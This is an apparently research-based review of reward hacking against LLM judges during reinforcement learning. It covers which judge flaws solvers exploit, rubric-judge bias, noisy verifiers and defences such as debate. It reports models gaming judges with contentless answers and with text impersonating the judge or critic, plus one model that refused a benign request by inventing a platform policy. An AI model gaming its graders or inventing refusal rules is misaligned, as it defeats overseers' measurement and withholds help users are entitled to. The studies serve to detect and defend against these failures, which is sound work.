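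A pattern counted as exploited if wrong answers that followed it and passed the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points as a share of the solver's test answers, and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure, which is its false-positive rate multiplied by how often the solver produced it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and was the one the solver produced most often in 2. In 5 runs, it led on neither measure.

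Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Patterns with twice the exposure took off in roughly half as many steps, and no pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took off in these runs. This suggests that a pattern needs a few hundred rewards before it becomes common. The patterns that took off had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they did.

The false-positive rate is still informative. The researchers also scored each measure on how well it separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate 0.937. The false-positive rate does well because judges rarely accept most of the patterns, and a low rate is enough to identify those as unexploited. It is worse at distinguishing exploited from unexploited patterns when the judge often accepts both.

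Six further runs tested that choice directly. The researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose each pair so that exposure and one of the two rates pointed to different patterns. Exposure picked the right one all six times. The table shows one run from each of the three pairs:

| Judge | Exploited first | Other pattern | Step when exploitation began |
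|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Produced 2.1%, accepted 61%: 3.3 rewards per step | Produced 0.6%, accepted 90%: 1.4 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Produced 2.5%, accepted 69%: 4.3 | Produced 0.7%, accepted 86%: 1.5 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Produced 1.4%, accepted 90%: 3.2 | Produced 1.9%, accepted 30%: 1.4 | 60 |

Lyu and colleagues also tested the two judges that Huang, Zeng and colleagues had compared. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% compared with 93.3% for the original. But on hard problems, the solver exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the seeded patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

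Accuracy may not reveal such a flaw because it depends on which answers are in the test. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 of the solver's ordinary answers. If contentless answers occur about once in 9,000 responses, a test of that size will usually include none. A judge can therefore score very well and still accept most answers of a kind that training later makes common.

The biggest reason for caution is that, in the main runs, contentless answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a normal dataset would contain. Three control runs without this seeding, against the most vulnerable judge, showed no exploitation. The runs with two seeded patterns are less artificial, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues saw similar exploitation without any seeding in a larger solver trained for longer. Still, all of Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small model,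 and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of it.

The researchers also tracked only known families of answers, so a stronger solver might find others. Some newer judges seem to resist the known families. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each seeded answer on at most 1.5% of the problems, so the researchers did not train against it.

A similar rule has worked on a much larger scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company predicted changes in behaviour while training Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. If π is the share of responses that show a behaviour and g is its reward advantage over the alternatives, the log-odds of the behaviour grow at a rate proportional to

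g × π × (1 − π)

When a behaviour is rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so its growth depends on how often it occurs multiplied by how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Exposure is similar but leaves out the comparison with the alternatives. After fitting one constant on a single run, Reflection AI used a related equation to predict how much rewards would rise in 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The company also predicted whether bad habits, such as unnecessary formatting, would spread or fade under different rewards. This evidence supports Lyu and colleagues' result only indirectly, because the 318 runs tested predictions about rewards, not about flaws in a judge.

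Reflection AI also had trouble with a judge that had reference answers. For factual questions, the judge initially chose among five reward levels based on correctness and confidence. It had to infer confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. This suggests that a reference answer prevents exploitation only in the part of the judgment it settles, which here was correctness. The company switched to three outcomes (correct, wrong and declined to answer) and tightened the judge's instructions.

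### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues ran their experiments on a set of hard problems, which the untrained solver had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a set of easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

GRPO's comparison within each group can explain much of this difference. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses. An accepted response earns 1, which is 1 − q above the group's average. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(8q(1 − q)/7), which gives

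advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Training reinforces a response more strongly when its advantage is larger. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges initially accepted about 20% of responses, so an accepted response had an advantage of √(7 × 0.8 / (8 × 0.2)), or 1.87. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, so the advantage was 0.70. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.7 times as much weight in training on a hard problem as on an easy one.

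Rejections matter too. A rejected response is below the group's average, and it falls further below when most of the others pass. The table uses the same two acceptance rates to compare patterns that the judge accepts 61% and 90% of the time:

| | Hard problems (q = 0.2) | Easy problems (q = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of an accepted response | 1.87 | 0.70 |
| Advantage of a rejected response | −0.47 | −1.25 |
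| Average for a pattern accepted 61% of the time | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Average for a pattern accepted 90% of the time | 1.64 | 0.51 |

On easy problems, a pattern that passes 61% of the time does slightly worse than the solver's ordinary answers, so training discourages it. A pattern that passes 90% of the time would still become more frequent, but only about a third as fast as on hard problems. It might become common in a run longer than 300 steps.

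When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with a measure that includes this average advantage, the score for separating exploited from unexploited patterns rose from 0.974 to 0.993. Most of the improvement came from easy problems, where some patterns had high exposure but were never exploited. The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

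### Later takeovers and blocked patterns

Exposure predicts which flaw the solver exploits first, but not always which one it exploits last. At the start of a run on hard problems, the judge accepts about 20% of responses, so patterns accepted 61% and 90% of the time can both become more common. The one that collects rewards faster spreads first. If that is the 61% pattern, the average acceptance rate in each group approaches 61% as the pattern fills the solver's output. Only responses that the judge accepts more often than that can then become more common.

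In three of the four runs where the researchers had seeded a common pattern alongside a rarer one that the judge accepted more often, the common pattern spread first. The rarer one followed 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the common one by step 300. In the fourth run, the rarer pattern had already disappeared from the solver's output, so training could not reinforce it. The judge's false-positive rate for a pattern therefore matters more later in training, as long as the solver still produces that pattern.

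Correct answers would also have an advantage at that point, since these judges accept nearly all of them. But the solver can repeat a contentless answer on any problem, including hard ones it can't reliably solve.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how such growth can reinforce itself. In their model, a fixed verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Each update moves the solver towards the responses the verifier accepts, in proportion to how common they are. The larger the share of wrong answers among the accepted responses, the more the update favours wrong answers.

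Learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones can strengthen or oppose this effect, because it may also make the solver more or less likely to give wrongly accepted answers. If it makes those answers unlikely enough, their share falls even though the verifier's flaw remains.

It is impossible to determine which is happening from the training record alone, because a correct answer and a wrongly accepted one both earn a reward of 1. Moya and colleagues prove that without further information about correctness, no monitor can determine whether any of the accepted responses are wrong. Lyu and colleagues could detect the exploitation because they checked the answers with an independent program.

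Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that automatically rejected one known exploit pattern, and the solver found another exploit every time. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This did not change which pattern became common first, because a different pattern had the highest exposure.

In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that had originally spread first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. In one run, the pattern with the next-highest exposure replaced it, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern did not spread because the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely more often than it accepted ordinary responses (26%). The pattern with the third-highest exposure spread instead.

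Blocking a pattern is still worthwhile if no other pattern has enough exposure to spread. In these experiments, though, a replacement was usually available because the researchers had seeded 14 patterns.

### Judges that score against a rubric

For tasks with no single right answer, such as giving medical advice, a judge often scores each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Rubric scoring is closer to VHG's five verdicts than answer-checking is, because the judge has to interpret written standards.

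Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to an LLM judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored responses against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Because they recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the model began to get the bonus more often but do worse on the task.

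The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. In those six, it tended to exploit a feature earlier if the feature had appeared more often in good responses during the first 60 steps. The researchers suspect that it did not exploit the bias in the other two because it rarely produced the feature, which fits the idea of exposure.

The model took longest to exploit self-praise on both datasets. Early in training, the odds of self-praise appearing in good responses were only slightly more than half the odds in other responses. Self-praising responses earned the bonus but tended to lose points on the task, so their overall advantage was smaller. Once the model had learned to exploit self-praise, its score on the health benchmark fell to 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a bias and 42.8 before training.

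How quickly an exploit spread also depended on how easy it was to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% for the format. The format also spread much more slowly after the model began to exploit it. These patterns are only suggestive because they come from just six cases.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied errors that judges make without an added bias. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models then applied the same rubrics to the responses. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted how many of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three models rejected.

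With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. GPT-4o-mini gave wrong credit about two to four times as often as GPT-OSS-120B before training and roughly seven times as often during training. Error rates on an untrained model's responses can therefore understate how much worse a weak judge will be in training.

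The most common failure was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. VHG's judge could make the same mistake when a problem asks for two quantities and the reference gives only one. The mix of failures barely changed during training, with none of the takeovers that Lyu and colleagues saw. This may be because the criteria varied from question to question, so no single trick satisfied them all.

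The rubrics were also incomplete, and using a stronger judge didn't fix that. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, and little penalised errors or irrelevant material. When the three frontier models used the rubrics to compare medical responses, they chose the response from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B over the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they chose the untrained model's response on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

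VHG's five verdicts have a similar gap. The triangle problem with a redundant condition could pass all five, because none of them depends on whether an added condition affects the mathematics.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of exploitation can follow a period of real improvement. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test responses. Both scores rose at first. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%.

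Yang and colleagues partly blame general criteria, such as "well-organized", that appear in many rubrics. A model that finds an easy way to satisfy one of them earns credit on every question whose rubric includes it. This is a concern for VHG too, because its judge applies the same five verdicts to every problem.

### What this suggests for setters

None of these studies trained a model to write problems, so any conclusion about setters is an inference. The main one is that a setter may learn a common flaw that the judge usually catches before a rare one that it usually misses. Suppose 10% of a setter's pairs give only one of two requested quantities, and the judge accepts 15% of these. Another 1% omit a necessary condition, and the judge accepts 70% of those. In 256 pairs, the judge would accept about 3.8 with the first flaw and 1.8 with the second.

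For a setter, the size of the reward also matters. The break-even calculation for VHG's gate compared the average rewards for good and bad pairs, but training can reinforce a flaw only if it occurs often enough. How fast a flaw spreads early in training should therefore depend on how often the setter produces it, how often the judge accepts it, and how much more reward an accepted pair with the flaw receives than the setter's other pairs.

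Setters also produce flawed outputs without artificial seeding. Most of the integration pairs from Lai and colleagues' setter failed the exact check at first. Many of those failures were probably unrelated mistakes, which are harder to reinforce than a contentless answer that works on every problem. Miscounting a factor in one solution doesn't do much to help the setter pass the judge with the next one. A flaw such as leaving out a condition is more worrying because the setter can repeat it with almost any seed.

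Fine-tuning could also introduce such habits by accident. If the judge that approved the setter's fine-tuning examples regularly misses one kind of flaw, some flawed examples will remain, and the setter may learn to imitate them. In Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs, a pattern needed to appear in only 2% of the fine-tuning examples to spread. In VHG's fine-tuning data for general mathematics, 2% would be about 30 examples. If the judge used in reinforcement learning misses the same flaw, the setter starts that stage already producing a flaw that the judge accepts.

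Easy problems may not protect a setter as they protected the solver. A setter's accepted pairs earn different rewards, so even when the judge accepts all eight pairs in a group, one wrongly accepted pair can earn far more than the rest. If the other seven are sound but easy, their rewards fall below the group's average, and training discourages pairs like them.

Blocking one flaw might also help only temporarily. VHG's rule filter blocks missing and degenerate answers, but the setter can still leave out conditions or give wrong references, and training may push it toward whichever of these now earns more reward.

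To predict which flaws training will find first, researchers would have to count each kind of flaw in a sample of the setter's output and test the judge on each kind separately. They could count only the flaws they had thought to look for. This limit is probably more serious for setters than for Lyu and colleagues' solver, because a problem can be unsound in many more ways than an answer can be empty.

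## How much judge error can training tolerate?

Whether a judge's errors ruin training depends largely on whether the model can predict them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. A judge makes random errors if it accepts one wrong answer in five, whatever the answer looks like, and systematic errors if it accepts any wrong answer containing the word "therefore". A model can learn to get wrong answers past the second judge by writing "therefore", but it can't predict which wrong answers the first will accept.

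### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a judge accepts right answers with probability 0.9 and wrong answers with probability 0.2, with its errors made at random. If accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0, right answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect judge, so training still favours right answers, but less strongly. The solver would learn nothing about correctness if the judge accepted both kinds equally often, and would get worse if the judge accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

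Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO. They call the difference between the two acceptance rates J, so here J = 0.7. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, σ, the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is

J / σ

The table applies this to the example:

| Share of the solver's answers that are right | Advantage with a perfect judge | Advantage with this judge | Signal that remains |
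|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

Of these three cases, judge errors degrade the signal most when only 10% of answers are right. Two-thirds of the answers the judge accepts are then wrong, because wrong answers are so common. But the judge is still more likely to accept a given right answer than a given wrong one, so the solver improves on average.

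Rad and colleagues predict that when J is positive, judge errors slow learning but don't change the final result. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs, the model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. But the prediction about the final result assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original model. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction on GSM8K with two small Qwen models, and random errors still reduced performance even with much more computation.

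### What random errors cost in practice

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the cost by adding errors to an exact check. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems with three tests each, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. With a chosen probability, they inverted every test result for all 16 of the model's attempts at a problem, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. They drew again each time the problem came up. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems without any added errors:

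| Probability of inversion | Best score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | – |
| 5% | 88.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 89.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 89.6 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 88.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 81.7 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 59.9 | 30.1 |

The loss was larger at 5% than at 20%, which suggests that differences of a point are mostly chance. The 95% confidence interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2 points. At 50%, the test results carry no information on average, but the model finished well above its untrained score of 48.7, probably because one part of the reward remained intact, a penalty for failing to present the program in a code block.

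Inverting all the results in a group is a fairly mild error. It reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so with inversion probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its normal size, which leaves 40% of the signal at p = 30%. When Plesner and colleagues instead inverted results separately for each attempt, a 10% rate lowered performance by 3.6 points, and inverting each test result separately lowered it by 4.6. These figures come from only two runs each, but they are probably the better guide to an LLM judge, which usually assesses each output separately and can therefore change how outputs rank within a group.

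Tolerance also varies between models. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on a competition benchmark with rewards inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted.

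Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with LLM judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 65.2 while the judge's reward kept rising. The solver may have learned to exploit this judge, but one run with each judge can't establish that. The paper's main result concerns errors redrawn at random, so it is narrower than the title. Plesner and colleagues state that those experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

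### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach the opposite conclusion using a different kind of error. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's own mistakes as reference answers. Earlier researchers had used the same data, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right and removed them. With every remaining reference wrong, the trained model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct references. With 10% wrong, the average loss was 1.5 points.

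Suppose a solver often gives 24 as the number of square divisors of 10!, but the right answer is 30. A judge that makes random errors sometimes rewards 24, but it rewards 30 more often. If the reference answer is 24, the judge always rewards 24 and never 30. The judge may accept right answers more often than wrong ones over the whole training set and still do the reverse on this problem. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on the wrong references than on correct ones, because it already tended to give those answers.

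Gupta and Joshi also attribute the disagreement to the kind of error, and this seems right, but the two titles exaggerate the disagreement. The error rates aren't comparable, because inverting half of all results leaves no information about correctness, while making half the references wrong leaves the other half intact. With half its references wrong, Zhu and Kang's model scored only about 3 points lower on the same competition benchmark. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's most frequent wrong answer as the false reference and found results close to normal in most settings when up to 30% of references were wrong. Persistent errors are clearly harmful, but "destructive" is too strong a word for their effect at moderate rates.

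Errors by human annotators can do more damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples had 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than those trained on the corrected ones.

### Which errors spread to new questions?

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to study what a model learns from its judge's errors. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

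In one experiment, the grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, always the same ones for each question. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is what chance would give. The models had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward on particular training questions.

A consistent error about one category had a very different effect. The LLM judges tended to assign lower probabilities to answers about the capitals of former states. One gave a probability of 0.96 that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, which was below its acceptance threshold of about 0.98. The 750 training questions included 12 former-state capitals that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, and this judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state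 capitals it had previously named correctly, none of which had appeared in training. It still named almost every present-day capital.

Yue and Vance tested whether so few verdicts could be responsible by copying a judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold and changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Over three runs each, Llama refused an average of 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them. The highest rate in any run with the answers accepted was 13%, and the lowest with them rejected was 79%. The models replied "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of new questions overall, so the usual measure of refusals would not have revealed the problem.

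Llama still knew nearly all the capitals it withheld after training with the strict judges. When the researchers prevented the trained models from replying "I don't know", about 95% of the answers they had withheld were right. The models' refusals also followed something closer to a rule than the judges' rejections did. One judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, but the model trained with it refused 89% of the time for former states and 5% for present-day ones.

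Yue and Vance compared several errors by dividing each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| Error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewarding arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejecting right answers to a random half of the questions of each type | 4% |
| Rewarding wrong answers that only one judge accepts | 9% |
| Rewarding long wrong answers | 67% |
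| Rejecting right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A setter gains most when a judge accepts bad pairs, so the reward for long wrong answers is a closer parallel than the capitals experiment, which concerns right answers that a judge rejects. That reward made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. In both cases, the model could recognise the pattern without knowing the answer.

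Zhu and Kang's wrong references lowered scores on new problems. This may be consistent with the finding about single verdicts, because mistakes from the same model probably share patterns, such as skipped steps, and training could reinforce those patterns along with the individual answers. In line with this explanation, Zhu and Kang's models wrote shorter solutions as the share of wrong references rose.

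### What a setter could learn

No experiment described here trained a setter against a judge with a known blind spot, so what follows is inference. Suppose two judges both accept 90% of sound pairs and 20% of bad ones. One makes random errors. The other accepts every problem that leaves out a necessary condition, such as a question about the square divisors of n! that never gives n, and rejects all other bad pairs. Its error rate on bad pairs is also 20% because a fifth of the setter's bad pairs have this flaw.

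Under VHG's reward, a sound pair that the solver gets right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 with either judge. A bad pair that the solver never matches earns an average of 0.2 with the first judge, whatever is wrong with it, but earns 1 with the second judge if the problem is missing a condition. Training with the second judge therefore strongly rewards the setter for leaving out conditions. As the setter does so more often, that judge's false-positive rate rises from 20% towards 100%, while the first judge's rate stays at 20%.

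LLM judges sometimes overlook missing conditions. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and LLM grading of university-level proofs, describes a graph-theory solution that failed to assume the graph was connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the omission and gave the solution 0.9 out of 1. This is only one example, and it concerns a proof rather than a generated problem.

Random errors are also more dangerous for a setter than for a solver. A solver can learn as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but a setter can still get more reward from bad pairs than from sound but easy ones, as the break-even calculation for VHG's gate shows. With the first judge's rates, this happens when the solver gets the sound problem right more than 78% of the time.

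Consistent false rejections could narrow the range of problems the setter writes. If a judge usually rejects sound geometry problems, for example, the setter may stop writing geometry, much as Llama stopped naming former capitals. The judge's acceptance rate would then rise, which might look like progress.

If a judge accepts a problem with a wrong reference answer, even through random error, the solver trains against that same wrong answer every time it sees the problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training reinforces a wrong reference only if the model can produce a matching answer; otherwise the problem is mostly wasted. VHG's pass-rate band removes problems whose reference the solver never matches, so the remaining wrong references are ones the solver already tends to produce, which is the kind Zhu and Kang studied.

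### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose researchers test two judges on 1,000 pairs. The first makes 100 random errors, so it is 90% accurate. The second wrongly accepts all 20 pairs that leave out a condition but makes no other errors, so it is 98% accurate. If training leads the setter to leave out a condition in half of its output, the second judge's accuracy falls to about 50%, while the first judge's stays at 90%. The seeded exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiments were also too rare at first to affect a test of accuracy.

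Egashira and colleagues show that a checker's error rate can be a poor guide to how well the trained model performs. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and altered an exact checker in several ways. One version rejected every right answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all right answers. A Qwen model trained with it learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, though later than usual. Another version accepted any output containing the word "python". The solver learned to write Python-like code and make up its result, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, the solver mostly put it in front of valid working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

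Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted answers within a fixed margin above or below the correct one. When they allowed the margin on only one side, the checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start of training, but the solver ended up worse, probably because it learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Even an accurate measurement of J before training can mislead. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, but only 6 points more often afterwards. J was positive both times, yet the solver's accuracy did not improve. Rad and colleagues' analysis assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but Zhou's solver had learned to write the wrong answers most likely to pass.

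## What makes a judge harder to exploit?

Training moves a model towards outputs that the judge gets wrong, so a defence can do well on a fixed set of outputs and still fail once a model trains against it. Making the judge commit to its own answer first works well on problems it can solve, and panels of judges add less protection than their size suggests. The papers described here tested several other defences on answers, programs and agents' actions, but not on problems that a setter wrote. These defences would need some changes to work in a system like VHG.

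### Judges that reason before scoring

One option is to let the judge think for longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using ordinary user requests that have no answer key. They treated the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. They then trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using the judges' scores as rewards.

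Every model trained against a judge that scored without reasoning first eventually exploited it. The training judge's scores rose while the gold judge's fell. Larger judges only delayed this. For models trained against reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising too, which looks like success.

The responses were bad. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, a trained Llama model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade the request. It then added a marker for the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The model did this consistently in the 100 or so responses the researchers read. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training, preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini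 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

The high gold scores were therefore not evidence of better responses, and may partly reflect how the reasoning judges learned. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the gold judge's reasoning, models trained against those judges learned to fool them but not the gold judge. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also pick up its blind spots, so that the same tricks work on both.

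A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training was a poor predictor of how hard it would be to exploit. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately, using rubrics from the gold judge, reached an agreement of 89.7 out of 100, while a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Yet the gold judge's scores fell for models trained against the larger judge and rose for those trained against the smaller one.

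Longer reasoning delayed the simpler kind of exploitation. Judges that reasoned for about 43 tokens led to more severe reward hacking than judges that reasoned for about 200, and the best gold scores came with judges that used nearly 1,000. But the reasoning judges used as many GPUs as the training itself, and a full run took about 120 hours.

A more accurate judge can also reduce exploitation without preventing it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K against judges that had no reference answers. The better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less deeply the models exploited it. But in 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy never rose by more than 4 points, even though the judges accepted more and more answers. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the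 smaller one no detectable gain, so the smaller model's lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

Giving VHG's judge more room to reason would be easy, but it would be harder to tell whether this helped. VHG's second judge might not show it, because a stronger judge can fall for a trick that a model learned against a weaker one. VHG's fixed layout and word limits leave less room for invented policies, though a setter could still add a line claiming to have checked the answer.

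### Training a verifier to find errors

Labels can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this by using the same model as teacher and student. Both are given the problem and an attempted solution, but only the teacher is given a reference solution. As the student writes a critique, training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student is also rewarded for reaching the right verdict.

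Suppose an attempt at the question about square divisors of 10! uses 2⁷ where the reference has 2⁸. The teacher can find the error by comparing the attempt with the reference, without solving the problem, while the student has to learn to find it from the attempt alone.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier by having Qwen3-8B revise its solutions in response to critiques for up to 20 rounds. On problems the model had originally solved less than 20% of the time, its final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one's were three to five times as likely to be correct. Simply fine-tuning the student on the teacher's critiques did not help.

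Repeated revision tests whether a verifier can be exploited, but much less severely than reinforcement learning does. The untrained verifier's scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stalled, whereas the trained verifier's acceptances became more reliable. When Wu and Raghunathan later trained the solver, they rewarded it for matching the correct answer and used the verifier only for feedback, so their results don't show whether the verifier would stay reliable if its verdict were the reward.

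The method needs trusted reference solutions, which a setter's new problems lack. Researchers could train the verifier on human-written problems and then apply it to generated ones. However, a reference solution helps the teacher find mistakes in a solution, not faults in a question. To teach the student to notice missing conditions, researchers could delete a condition from a sound problem and show only the teacher the original. It is unclear how well this would carry over to flaws that a setter introduces.

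### Debate

Another approach is to keep the judge unchanged but show it an argument against the solution. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A solver writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

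A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles and trains in both. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed. It solves about 67% of the problems on its own. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

They measured reward hacking by how closely the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is useful here because it falls when a judge starts accepting everything, even if most answers are right. In Zhou's main GSM8K experiment, for example, the coefficient would have fallen from about 0.28 to about 0.1.

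Without a critic, the judge's correlation fell steadily during training, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. That percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with correct answers. The lasting accuracy is probably the more important result, since without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

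The critic also changed how the solver behaved. Without one, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, doing so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them later. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not learn to insert such text, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

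Debate's main weakness is that the critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post that accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse, but it may also keep the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even with the limit, critics used capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic flaws. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because its reward depended on winning.

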